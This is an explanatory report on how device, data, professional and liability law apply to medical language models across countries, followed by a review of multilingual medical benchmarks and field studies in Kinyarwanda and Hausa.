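# Medical language models across languages and countries: the conditions and rules for their use

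## What medical language models are and which rules reach them

A medical language model is a language model that people use to answer questions, give advice or write about a patient's health. Some are general-purpose chatbots, and others are models that a company or hospital has trained further on medical text. Patients ask them about symptoms, clinicians ask about diagnoses and doses, and hospitals use them to draft notes and translate leaflets. One model can do all of this in dozens of languages, in almost any country with an internet connection. The rules are mostly national, and each country (or, for some matters, the European Union) has its own laws on medical devices, health records, who may practise medicine and who pays when a patient is harmed. Legislators wrote most of these laws with scanners, pills and doctors in mind.

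### How the models produce an answer

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers set these by running the model over huge amounts of text and correcting it whenever it predicts the next word badly. The model relies heavily on a mechanism called attention, which computes, for each word, how much weight to give every other word in the passage. Nakamura, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare*, compare this to a doctor reading a chart, who connects "fever" with chills and a raised white cell count and passes over a recent trip. The right weights depend on the place, since in a clinic that sees imported malaria, the trip would be one of the first things to ask about. In a later stage of training, people rate the model's answers and developers adjust the parameters to favour the answers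 that score well.

To answer a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Unless a developer has added a search of reference documents, nothing in this process checks the answer against a source. The software usually picks with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. The probabilities also depend on how the question is worded, because different wordings resemble different kinds of training text. "My son is burning up" and "male, 2 years, 39.2 °C for 24 hours" may describe the same child, but the first resembles a post on a parents' forum and the second a case report.

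A change of language is a much bigger change of input. The web holds vastly more medical text in English than in Hausa or Kinyarwanda, which are low-resource languages, meaning they have little digital text or labelled data from which a model can learn. A model may carry over much of what it learnt in English, but how much has to be measured for each language. The text in a given language may also come from a different health system, so the advice can differ in substance as well as fluency. One response is to train mainly on the local language. *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare* (Fareed, Fatima and colleagues, 2025) describes HyperCLOVA, a model for Korean, as better on linguistic nuance and cultural fit, at the risk of excluding or misrepresenting other populations.

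### What an update changes

Most users reach the strongest current models, often called frontier models, over the internet from the company that runs them. When the company replaces a model, products built on it can change at once, even though the clinic has installed nothing and the screen looks the same. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* reports that vendors sometimes withhold the precise version identifier, and that some do not guarantee a stable version for the length of a study. It recommends that researchers record the dates of use and keep samples of the output, since the model they tested may soon be unavailable.

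The company that sells a medical tool often does not control the model inside it. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, addresses this problem in its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026). The draft's list of risks for device makers to control includes a loss of performance after a third party changes its general-purpose model.

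A clinic can avoid silent updates by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The downloaded copy stays the same until someone changes it. Some of these models are small enough to run on the clinic's own computer or on a phone without a network connection. But, as Fareed and colleagues point out, no central provider is responsible for the model, and the institution has to set up its own validation.

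### Device law, from intended purpose to monitoring

Four bodies of law can apply to these tools. Device law governs products, health-data law governs information about patients, professional regulation governs clinicians, and liability law determines who compensates patients who are harmed.

Whether device law applies to a product depends on its intended purpose, the use that the manufacturer states for it. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) defines a medical device as any article, including software, that its manufacturer intends for purposes such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. Software that serves such a purpose without being part of a physical device is "software as a medical device". The manufacturer is the legal person that places the product on the market under its own name and is responsible for its safety. A start-up that builds a fever app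 on another company's model and sells it under its own brand is the app's manufacturer, even though it did not train the model. The deployer is the hospital, clinic, company or ministry that puts the tool into use.

Regulators infer this intent from a product's specifications and instructions, not from what its maker privately had in mind. The UK definition in *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software*, guidance from the medicines and devices regulator MHRA, also includes promotional material. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* observes that the public increasingly uses general-purpose models for clinical decisions, although providers state that people should not. A chatbot's disclaimer is some evidence of intent, but so is an advertisement showing a worried parent with a thermometer.

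IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) lists what a good statement of purpose contains: the medical purpose, condition, patients, users, setting, contraindications, the software's inputs, its outputs and where those fit into care. It advises manufacturers against very general or open-ended wording. It also treats two otherwise identical products with different contexts of use as distinct devices. This rule matters for language models because hundreds of products can use the same model.

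The risk class comes next. IMDRF's 2014 scheme crosses the state of the patient with the weight that the software's output has in the decision:

| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care (triage, next test, aid to diagnosis) | Output only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the highest potential impact. A product for several conditions takes the highest category that applies to any of them. If lay people will use the software in a serious situation without a specialist's support, the situation counts as critical. IMDRF does not offer these categories as legal classes, and countries have their own classifications. The EU has its own classes. In the US, the regulator's call for comment on generative devices (FDA, 2026) accompanied a paper that ranks functions by autonomy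 and potential harm, according to *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

A product's risk class largely determines how much review it needs before sale. For a low-risk product, many countries accept the manufacturer's own declaration that it meets the requirements. For higher-risk products, a regulator or an independent body examines the evidence first. The basic controls in WHO's model framework for national device laws (2017) include a declaration of conformity, labelling rules and a ban on misleading advertising. The framework adds a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. The main part of a clinical tool's documentation is clinical validation, the evidence that the tool works as intended with the patients, staff and setting it is meant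 for.

Post-market monitoring is the collection of evidence on a device's performance and harms while it is in use. IMDRF recommends that software makers gather complaints and user feedback, detect errors automatically and consider keeping logs that would let an investigator reconstruct an incident. If a change alters the software's stated purpose, the maker has to determine its category again, and it should verify and validate changes before release. All this is harder for software than for a hip implant because copies spread beyond the maker's control and several versions may be in use at once.

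### Why open-ended software fits badly

IMDRF's 2025 document includes a sample statement of purpose with blanks for the conditions, the patients and the users. For a chatbot that accepts any question, the accurate entries would be "all conditions" and "everyone". IMDRF advises against such open-ended wording, and if the software also diagnoses or treats, the highest-category rule would put it in category IV. A manufacturer therefore has good reason to state a narrow purpose, such as fever in children under five, even though the model can still answer questions about chest pain. That statement is accurate only if the manufacturer blocks the other answers, which is hard to do reliably with free text.

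Medical language models are also hard to test. A reviewer can run an insulin-dose calculator across the whole range of plausible inputs, but nobody can do that for free text in forty languages. IMDRF accepted in 2014 that testing alone cannot establish that software is safe. In 2025 it added that experts lack a broadly agreed way to estimate the probability of a software failure, and suggested setting that probability to 1 and reasoning from the other factors, chiefly the severity of the harm. This is workable for a tool with one job, but it gives little guidance for a model that may discuss anything, because the harm could range from wasted time to death.

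Current device rules are mostly written for "locked" algorithms, according to *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, and do not fit models that are continuously updated. A manufacturer can ask regulators to approve updates in advance, within set bounds. But this only works if the manufacturer knows what is changing, and a start-up that rents a frontier model may not find out until afterwards. The start-up can try to contract for a frozen version, which it could use until the vendor retires it.

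IMDRF warns that generative models may need considerations beyond those in its draft. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British officials discussed frameworks better suited to these models at an industry conference in October 2026.

### Data, licences and liability

Health-data law covers information about patients, so it applies whether or not the tool counts as a medical device. It governs who may collect data about an identifiable patient, for what purpose and for how long, whether a company may train a model on the data, and whether the data may leave the country. Fareed and colleagues contrast the main American health-privacy law, which relies on control by institutions, with the EU's general data law, which centres on the individual's rights and requires consent or another lawful basis. Where a law binds only certain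 institutions, such as hospitals and insurers, a sentence about a child's fever may be strongly protected in a nurse's record but much less so in a consumer chatbot.

Professional regulation applies to people, determining who may diagnose or prescribe and who can lose a licence for doing it badly. A model normally holds no licence, so a nursing board can regulate it only through the nurse who uses it. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care*, note that clinicians remain legally and ethically accountable for care even when a model's summary hides where a statement came from or how uncertain it is. This makes the clinician's check very important, but fluent text lowers vigilance, an effect known as automation bias. Nakamura and colleagues give examples of the errors clinicians can miss as a result, such as left for right or milligrams for grams.

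Liability law applies after someone is hurt. The possible defendants are the clinician, the deployer, the manufacturer and the company behind the underlying model, and each can blame another. *A roadmap for medical large language models* attributes the problem to unclear boundaries between the clinician's judgement, the institution's governance and the system's recommendation. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that American provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the tools' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

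### A child's fever in three products

Suppose a two-year-old has had a temperature of 39.2 °C since yesterday, and three products use the same model to respond.

**(a) A general information service.** A parent types in the question at home. If the company offers only what a health handbook contains, it can argue that the product has no medical purpose and that device law does not apply. The argument weakens as the answers become personal. A handbook might say that fever in toddlers often passes within a few days, but telling a parent "your son can wait until Monday" is triage. A regulator that does find a medical purpose could treat the situation as critical, because the user is a lay person without support, fever can be the first sign of meningitis, and IMDRF names children as an example of a fragile population. The service would then fall in category II if it informs and III if it triages.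 No licensed professional takes part, so professional regulation largely does not apply unless the authorities treat the advice itself as unlicensed practice. Data law covers what the company keeps from the conversation. If harm occurred, a court would have to decide what the company owed to a parent who had clicked past a disclaimer.

**(b) Clinical decision support for a nurse.** This software advises a health worker, who makes the decision. The nurse enters the child's age, temperature and breathing rate, and the tool suggests danger signs to look for and a next test. The medical purpose is now plain. The output drives care, so the category is III if the situation is critical and II if it is serious. The nurse's licence also matters, because the rules of the profession determine whether a nurse may assess this child and send the family home. The clinic, as deployer, has to train its staff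 and decide who reports errors. If the child's details pass from the clinic's records to a vendor, the transfer needs a legal basis. If things go wrong, a dispute may arise because the nurse followed bad advice or overrode good advice.

**(c) A system that prescribes.** The software orders an antibiotic and a dose, and no human approves the order. In a critical situation this is category IV. Device approval would not settle whether the law lets anything other than a licensed person prescribe, or whether a pharmacist may dispense on such an order. If a doctor must sign, the product is decision support again, though the doctor's review may be careful or cursory. Without a signature, no clinician reviews the order before the child is treated, and attention after an injury shifts to the manufacturer and the deployer.

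Now the company wants to sell the nurse's tool elsewhere. A new country and a new language reopen different questions.

| Question | Second country, same language | Same country, second language |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a device, and in which class? | Ask again under the new law | Usually the same answer, unless the language brings new users, such as parents |
| May the company sell it? | Ask again; an earlier approval may help | The approval may not cover the new version |
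| Does it work? | Ask again for local patients, diseases and drugs | Ask again for questions and answers in that language |
| May the data go to the vendor? | Ask again | Mostly the same, unless a translation company also receives the text |
| May this nurse act on the advice? | Ask again | Same rule, but the nurse must understand the answer |
| Who pays for harm? | Ask again | Same law, possibly with a translation supplier as another defendant |

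Shared guidance only partly reduces the differences between jurisdictions' rules, because not all of them apply it in full. IMDRF (2025) surveyed which jurisdictions apply its document on the clinical evaluation of software. Australia, Brazil, China, the EU and the United States apply it; Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom apply it in part; and Argentina does not apply it.

### Translation, local adaptation and clinical validation

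Translating a tool means putting its screens, instructions and answers into another language. In 2014 IMDRF mentioned translation alongside units of measurement, as a matter of display. That was reasonable for software with a fixed list of messages, because a translator could translate each message once and a clinician could check it. A language model computes its answer from the user's words, so changing the language can change the advice. A developer can instead use machine translation to put the user's words into English for the model and to translate its answer back. This leaves the model unchanged but adds two steps where errors can occur. In everyday Swahili, *homa* can mean fever in general or malaria in particular, so a machine translator that always writes "fever" may lose what a mother meant.

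Local adaptation means fitting the tool to a place's language, treatment guidelines, available drugs, beliefs and referral routes. For the feverish child, it might mean an early malaria test, a syrup in the strength that local pharmacies stock, and a hospital the family can reach tonight. A tool can need adapting even when it needs no translation, because nurses in London and Lagos may both work in English and still need different advice. IMDRF counts a mismatch between a model's data and the clinic where it will run among the risks of training.

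Clinical validation is still needed to show that a translated or adapted tool works. Developers often cite benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions and scoring rules for comparing models, but *A roadmap for medical large language models* stresses that strong scores do not guarantee safe use with patients. Validating the fever tool would mean having nurses use it in that kind of clinic, in that language, with the children who actually come in, and checking whether the very sick ones reached hospital in time. The evidence applies to the version of the model that was tested, so if the vendor replaces that version a month later, the manufacturer has to show that the findings still hold.

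## One set of medical questions in nine languages: the HealMed tests

Studying how nurses use a fever tool in every language would take years, so most of the evidence on language comes from benchmarks. Most medical benchmarks were first written in English, and a developer who wants a score for Zulu usually machine-translates an English test. If the score is low, the model may be weak in Zulu, the translation may be bad, or both. A team centred on the University of Tokyo tried to separate these two causes in *HealMed* (August 2026) by having medical experts correct every translated question.

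### The questions and the models

The team took 1,000 English items from nine existing datasets. Of these, 300 are multiple-choice questions, many of them from Spanish, American and Chinese medical exams. Another 300 are natural language inference tasks, in which the model reads two statements, such as a line from a patient's history and a claim about the patient, and decides whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or (in one of the two datasets) leaves it open. The remaining 400 are open questions, half of which members of the public sent to the US National Library of Medicine.

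The items were then machine-translated into German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The team reused translations for seven of these languages from GlobMed, a larger dataset that Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built for *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*. Two medical experts, both fluent in English and the target language, checked each item. The first rated the translation for accuracy, fluency and completeness, and corrected it where necessary. The second independently rated the original translation, checked the corrections and fixed any remaining errors. The work involved 23 physicians and other medical experts and took two years. The team also kept the uncorrected translations so that it could test the same models on both versions.

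The HealMed team tested 14 models. Five were proprietary models, which users can access through a company but cannot download: GPT-5.4 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Flash from Google, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic. Six were general-purpose open-weight models: DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 72B, and Qwen3 32B with and without its reasoning mode, counted as two models. The last three, HuatuoGPT-o1 72B, MedGemma 27B and MediPhi, were open-weight models with further medical training. Every prompt was in the language of the question.

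### What an average hides

The team counted Thai, Swahili and Zulu as lower-resource languages and the other six as higher-resource. It subtracted each model's mean accuracy in the first group from its mean in the second. On the multiple-choice and inference items, this resource gap was 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points for the five proprietary models. It was 9.7 to 26.8 points for the other nine, including 13.6 to 20.8 for the three medically specialised models.

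The mean for the lower-resource group hides large differences between its three languages. Averaged over all 14 models, accuracy fell by 5.9 points from English to Thai, 15.4 to Swahili and 28.9 to Zulu. The fall in Thai was slightly smaller than in Japanese (6.1) or Chinese (6.5). The group's mean loss is about 17 points, so a hospital in Bangkok that relied on it would overestimate the loss in Thai, while a hospital in Durban would greatly underestimate the loss in Zulu.

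An average over all nine languages hides even more. The figures below average the scores that the HealMed team lists for the six multiple-choice and inference datasets, with each dataset weighted equally.

| Model | Nine-language average | English | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 84% | 84% | 83% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 86% | 82% | 82% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65% | 71% | 65% | 61% | 50% |
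| MedGemma 27B | 66% | 77% | 68% | 61% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65% | 77% | 70% | 45% | 26% |

The last three models have similar scores in the first column, but in Zulu, Gemma 3 gets about twice as many answers right as Qwen2.5. Proprietary models can also have a weak language that a summary figure doesn't show, though the differences are smaller. Claude Sonnet 5 has a resource gap of only 5.5 points because it does well in Thai and Swahili, but its score drops 13 points from English to Zulu.

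MediPhi, with 3.8 billion parameters, is the only model in the panel that would fit comfortably on a clinic's laptop. It scored 66% in English, 30% in Swahili and 27% in Zulu. Clinics with the worst internet connections have the most use for a small local model, and they are often in places where people speak languages like Swahili and Zulu.

Some of the lowest scores are too low to be explained by a lack of medical knowledge alone. On one set of Spanish exam questions, Qwen2.5 got 7 of 75 right in Zulu. A sample question from that set has five options, so blind guessing would have got about 15. The prompt told the model, in Zulu, to reply with a single letter, and the software cut off replies after 32 tokens (short pieces of text). The model probably often failed to return a usable letter. The patient is no better off either way, but the developer needs to know the cause, because teaching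 a model to follow instructions in Zulu differs from teaching it medicine.

Medical training did not reliably narrow the gap between languages. MedGemma, a medically trained version of Gemma 3, scored 6 points higher than Gemma 3 in English but 9 points lower in Zulu. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model built on Qwen2.5, scored higher than Qwen2.5 by 4 points in English and 18 in Zulu, but it still scored 37 points lower in Zulu than in English.

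Small differences in these tables mean little because each multiple-choice set has 75 questions per language and each model answered them once, usually with some randomness switched on. A score near 80% on 75 questions can move by about nine points either way by chance, but the drop in Zulu is far larger than that.

### Why Thai held up

The HealMed results do not explain why models perform so much better in Thai than in Zulu. Yang and colleagues suggest three causes of weak performance in a language: little general text, little medical text, and software that splits words into many small fragments before the model processes them. Languages with the same resource label differ in these respects. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cross-Lingual Degradation in Multilingual Medical VQA* (2026), which covers questions about medical images, found a difference of only one point between one group of languages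 (Chinese, Spanish, French and Japanese) and another (Thai, Arabic and Bulgarian).

Another possibility is that the model has learned the medical knowledge but cannot use it in some languages. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) raises this possibility for Arabic, where multilingual medical models still trail by about fifteen points. The HealMed team saw a hint of how this might happen when it read 15 of HuatuoGPT-o1's answers in each of three languages. The model reasoned mostly in Japanese about Japanese questions and in Chinese about Chinese ones, but it reasoned in English in all seven Thai answers with visible reasoning. The sample is tiny, but if this pattern is common, a model's skill in a language may depend largely on how well it can translate into English and back.

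### The free-text answers and the model that graded them

Ten of the models also answered the 400 open questions. Grading thousands of long answers in nine languages by hand was impractical, so the team used another model, GPT-5.5, as the judge. It received the question, an expert-verified reference answer and the model's answer, then scored the model's answer from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria: completeness, agreement with the reference, fit with medical consensus, clinical appropriateness and safety.

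About 10% of English answers had an average score below 3, compared with 23% in Thai, 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu. In Zulu, the judge flagged faulty medical terms in 64% of answers, serious fluency problems in 53%, and the wrong language or a confusing mixture in 31%. It gave 22.5% of Zulu answers a safety score of 2 or lower. The team checked four proprietary models for outright refusals and found few, so a user whose language a model handles badly will usually still get an answer. The highest refusal rate was 2%, for the older GPT-4o in Zulu.

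The team checked the judge's marks against those of medical experts on 45 answers each in Thai, Chinese and Japanese. The marks nearly matched in Thai. In Japanese, the judge's marks were 0.76 points lower on average, and the concordance coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.11. One Japanese answer listed general advantages and drawbacks of gene-sequencing technologies. The expert gave it 4.6, but the judge gave it 3.8 because the answer did not compare the platforms one by one. The prompt had told the models to give only the answer, so the judge was partly penalising them for following instructions.

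Nobody ran this check in Swahili or Zulu, the two languages in which the judge flagged the most problems. GPT-5.4, which comes from the same company as the judge, averaged 4.19 on the public's health questions in English but 4.46 in Zulu. It may give better medical advice in Zulu, but it seems more likely that the judge scores Zulu answers more leniently. The multiple-choice results are better evidence for the size of the language gap because they don't need a judge.

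### What happened when experts corrected the translations

The experts rated the machine translations highly, with averages above 4.7 out of 5 on each criterion. Swahili was lowest, at 4.5 for accuracy. The experts changed about 5% of the words overall and only 1.1% in Zulu. Yet when the team ran the models on the corrected questions, scores rose or fell by an average of 5.8 points in Zulu, 4.9 in Thai and 3.8 in Swahili.

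Correcting a translation can raise a score by making a nonsensical question answerable. One example in the reviewers' instructions was a translation that turned "bachelor's degree" into "single man's degree". A correction can also lower a score when the clumsy original stayed close to English, because a model trained mostly on English may handle such wording better than the phrasing a local doctor would use. The results on the open questions fit this explanation, with lower scores on the corrected version in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset. The team suspects that the judge also handled literal translations better.

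Sometimes a medical term has no single correct translation. The Thai clinician whom the team consulted said that many technical terms have no authoritative Thai version, so doctors use the English terms. If a translator puts every term into Thai, the question no longer sounds like one a Thai doctor would ask.

Chance probably accounts for part of the movement. The averages of 3.8 to 5.8 points ignore direction, so random ups and downs add to them instead of cancelling out. The 0.2-point shift in the English control, where the questions did not change, is not directly comparable because it is a mean in which ups and downs cancel. Even if translation caused all of the movement, an effect of about 6 points cannot explain the 29-point loss in Zulu, because that loss remained after the experts' corrections. An effect of that size could still easily reverse the order of two models 3 points apart.

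The quality of the corrections also depends on who made them. The 23 experts list affiliations in the Americas, Asia and Britain, and none in Africa. Their affiliations do not show which languages they speak, but clinicians practising in Durban or Dar es Salaam might have changed more than 1 or 2% of the words.

### CLINIC and GlobMed

Two other large benchmarks find much the same ordering. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in 15 languages on 18 tasks that measure trustworthiness, such as admitting uncertainty, protecting private details and resisting manipulation. GPT-4o wrote the questions from health leaflets that professionals had already translated. On average, the models did best in high-resource languages and worst in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali. When told to decline if unsure, the small model Phi-4-mini scored 91% for honesty in mid-resource languages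 but 25% in low-resource ones.

Medically trained models also did poorly in CLINIC. One test asked about drugs approved in 2025, after the models' training had ended, and told the models to decline if they did not know the drug. GPT-4o-mini declined at least 94% of the time in every language group, while the medical model OpenBioLLM-8B declined 34% of the time in the high-resource group. The models are now old, and Ghosh and colleagues report results mainly by language group, so a better result in Swahili could mask a very weak one in Hausa.

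GlobMed covers 56 models, more than HealMed, and runs each test five times. Its 12 test languages include Swahili, Zulu, Yoruba and Wolof, and nearly every model did significantly worse in these four. GlobMed is not independent confirmation of HealMed, because the two share source datasets and most of their translations. In GlobMed, the open-weight gpt-oss-120B averaged 74.7%, close to the best proprietary model's 77.3%. Open-weight models seem further behind in HealMed, but most of those it tested date from 2024 or early 2025, and four of its five proprietary models are newer. Yang and colleagues also trained small models on medical questions in all 12 languages, and one with 4 billion parameters rose from 43.8% to 62.2%. It was trained on the same kinds of questions as the test, so the gain in a clinic may be smaller.

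GlobMed also gives a reason for caution about exam-style scores. In one dataset the model chooses between two answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. Qwen2.5 72B scored 71% in Wolof, 65% in English and 29% in Zulu. Wolof is unlikely to be its best language. The model probably chose mostly one answer in Wolof and mostly the other in Zulu, and one of those answers was correct more often in the test.

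Other African languages may be harder for models than Zulu. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) lists Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic among the African languages in which Google's Gemini 2.0 was best at sorting texts by topic. In Yoruba, the test itself is not very reliable. Experts gave GlobMed's Yoruba translations 3.74 out of 5 for accuracy, and the two reviewers' ratings fell in the same broad band for only 53% of items.

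### Newer models

Companies have already replaced several of the models in HealMed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, describes it as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, which HealMed covers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on 3 September, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page now marks that model as deprecated in favour of GPT-6.2 Astra. Since GPT-5.4 scored only 6 points lower in Zulu than in English, its successors may also show little gap on questions of this kind, but this would have to be measured. Better results from newer models would not help a clinic that runs an older open-weight model offline.

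Recent multilingual results for the top models mostly concern general knowledge. A commenter in Hacker News' *System Card* thread listed averages of 93.2%, 92.9% and 90.5% on three multilingual tests for Anthropic's June 2026 models. An average of 93% over forty languages would barely change if the score in one language fell to 60%.

### What a regulator could require

If the start-up with the fever tool wanted to sell it in English, Thai and Zulu, a regulator could reasonably demand a separate score for each language, along with the number of questions and the exact version of the model. It could also demand new scores whenever the version changes. Companies can do this. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* reports that OpenAI had professionals translate a general knowledge test into 13 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, and published results for each. A medical test is slow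 to build but can be rerun quickly. The regulator would want to keep some questions secret, since developers can train on public ones.

The regulator could also ask who checked the translations, as an American rule on machine translation requires for some texts that patients receive. It could require clinicians to grade a sample of free-text answers in every language on the label. This would be the expensive part, and the HealMed team could not recruit enough clinicians to do it in all of its languages. If the start-up has no results for a language, the regulator could require it to leave that language out of the tool's intended purpose and show what the tool does when a parent uses that language anyway.

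The evidence does not support a pass mark, because nobody has shown how many sick children a nurse would miss with a tool that scores 79% in Zulu, compared with one that scores 73%. A cap on how far scores may fall from English would also work badly, because Gemma 3 loses less than MedGemma between English and Thai but gets fewer of the Thai questions right. A regulator also could not use Thai results in place of Zulu results just because both languages count as lower-resource, or accept a model's medical training in place of a test.

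Even an excellent score in Zulu would not show that the tool is adapted to a clinic in KwaZulu-Natal, because translating a question about an American patient changes only its language. Researchers working in Kinyarwanda and Hausa have instead looked at local questions and national guidelines.

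## Local questions and national guidelines: studies in Kinyarwanda and Hausa

Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, briefly trained people who give basic care and refer patients in their own communities. They need to know what to do about the child in front of them with the drugs and clinics nearby, so whether a model can pass an American exam in Kinyarwanda matters little to them. Two studies from 2026 come closer to testing what these workers need. One gave five models questions from Rwandan health workers, and the other marked models' answers in English and Hausa against Nigeria's national treatment guidelines. Their results look contradictory at first, because models beat local doctors in the Rwandan study, even in Kinyarwanda, while most of the models in the Hausa study scored about the same as no answer.

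### Questions from 101 Rwandan health workers

In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) trained 101 community health workers from four districts to describe a typical patient, say what they had considered and done, and ask a clinician for advice. The workers recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda on their phones. Six nurses rejected 1,534 because the recording was poor or the question left out something a clinician would need. Of the 5,609 that remained, 1,133 were about malaria.

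Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses answered the questions as if the workers had contacted an advice service. Gemini 2 Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini and two open-weight models, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B, which has extra medical training, also answered them. For a random sample of questions, six senior Rwandan doctors then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, such as agreement with medical consensus, omissions and likelihood of harm. The team had added or adapted two of these, understanding of local context and potential for demographic bias, after consulting people in Rwanda. The final sample had 506 questions, including 105 that the models answered and the doctors rated in Kinyarwanda.

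One health worker asked about a 52-year-old woman, weighing 38 kilograms, who had been speaking loudly during a commemoration of the 1994 genocide. The worker had taken her somewhere quiet and wanted to know what else to do. The clinician replied in a few lines that the woman might have post-traumatic stress disorder and needed a psychiatrist. Gemini's answer was many times longer. It included breathing exercises, a warning against asking about the events themselves, and the possibility that the woman's weight was a sign of malnutrition, which the clinician had not mentioned. It also listed the kinds of places where the worker might send her for help, with advice to find out which were close.

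In English, Gemini averaged 4.56, GPT-4o averaged 4.53, and Meditron came last of the five models at 3.99. All five outscored the clinicians. Gemini outscored the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points, and by at least 0.38 on every quality. In Kinyarwanda, Meditron's output was unusable. The other four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower than in English but still outscored the clinicians. The paper contradicts itself about DeepSeek R1, one of these four. Its results include the model, but its methods section says that DeepSeek could not work in Kinyarwanda and leaves it out of the cost comparison.

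The models' lead over clinicians probably overstates how much better their advice was. The general practitioners scored well for avoiding irrelevant content (4.02) but badly for omissions (3.38), which is to be expected when people are paid US$5.43 per answer to type short replies to strangers. Length is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) found that human raters of these answers only slightly preferred longer ones. A bigger concern is that the nurses removed about a fifth of the recorded questions. Many of these were presumably vague or incomplete, and a tool in daily use would have to deal with them as well.

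### 128 answers in English and Hausa

Hausa has tens of millions of speakers in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in matching English and Hausa versions. For each disease, one question asks for the standard treatment, one describes an emergency, one invites a dangerous answer and one asks whether a traditional remedy is enough. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop the drugs. Nigeria's guidelines call for six months of treatment, and stopping early is a major cause of drug resistance. Answering yes contradicts an explicit national rule, so grading that answer depends little on the rater's judgment.

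The team ran five small models locally, each with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and used one frontier model from Google's Gemini family over the internet. Two fluent Hausa speakers independently gave each answer 2 points if it was correct, 1 if it was partial, 0 if it was wrong, missing or unintelligible, and −1 if it was actively harmful. The local models' average score fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa, and the frontier model's fell from 2.00 to 1.75.

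The local models failed in different ways. MedGemma 4B, one of two with medical training, timed out on most of the Hausa questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered many of them in Swahili, which is unrelated to Hausa. Gemma 2 9B did best, with an average of 0.67, and usually failed by refusing to answer. Qwen2.5 7B's score dropped the most, from 1.83 to −0.33, and it tended to give harmful answers. A patient can see that a model has timed out and may ask someone else. Fluent bad advice is more dangerous because the people most likely to ask are the least able to spot the mistake.

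It is unclear how often the answers were dangerous. The raters agreed well on correctness, with a kappa of 0.70, but poorly on harm, with a kappa of 0.22 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Nearly all of their 22 disagreements about harm concerned garbled or evasive Hausa answers to emergencies. One rater called these harmful because someone who needed urgent advice did not get it, while the other looked only for harmful content. The team then adopted a rule that such answers count as harmful only in emergencies, which lowered the share of the local models' Hausa answers rated harmful from 38% to 25%. Since the team wrote the rule after seeing the disagreement, neither figure is reliable. The second rater also put the local models' average at +0.18 instead of −0.03, so it is safer to describe their Hausa answers as useless on average than as harmful.

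The study is very small, especially for the frontier model. Five local models each answered 12 questions in both languages, producing 120 of the 128 answers, so only 8 came from the frontier model. Gabriel and colleagues explain that some of its calls failed, and the averages they report for each disease are possible only if all eight of its answers were about tuberculosis. If so, the finding that a frontier model can handle medical Hausa rests on four answers, none of them about malaria or sickle cell disease. On the same four questions, the local models averaged about 0.05 and the frontier model averaged 1.75.

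### Why both results can be right

| | Rwandan study | Hausa study |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 506, from community health workers | 12, written by the research team |
| Standard for a good answer | Judgement of senior doctors | National treatment guidelines |
| Raters | Six Rwandan doctors | Two Hausa speakers without clinical qualifications |
| Scale | 1 to 5 | −1 to 2 |
| Average loss in the local language | 0.15 (four models) | Frontier 0.25, local 1.60 |
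| Loss as a share of the scale | 4% | Frontier 8%, local 53% |

The Rwandan study's good results come from large models running in data centres. It did not test any model small enough to run on a clinic's laptop, the kind that did badly in Hausa. Both studies found that the strongest models perform slightly worse in the local language. A Kenyan study, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, also concludes that frontier models generalise well to front-line African healthcare, though it calls for adaptation to local languages and contexts.

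Language also matters, since the local models answered the same questions reasonably well in English. How much performance drops depends on the combination of model and language. In HealMed, for example, performance in Zulu dropped far more for some models than for others. Size only partly determines how well a model handles a language. Meditron has 70 billion parameters, many times more than Gemma 2 9B, but it was still no use in Kinyarwanda.

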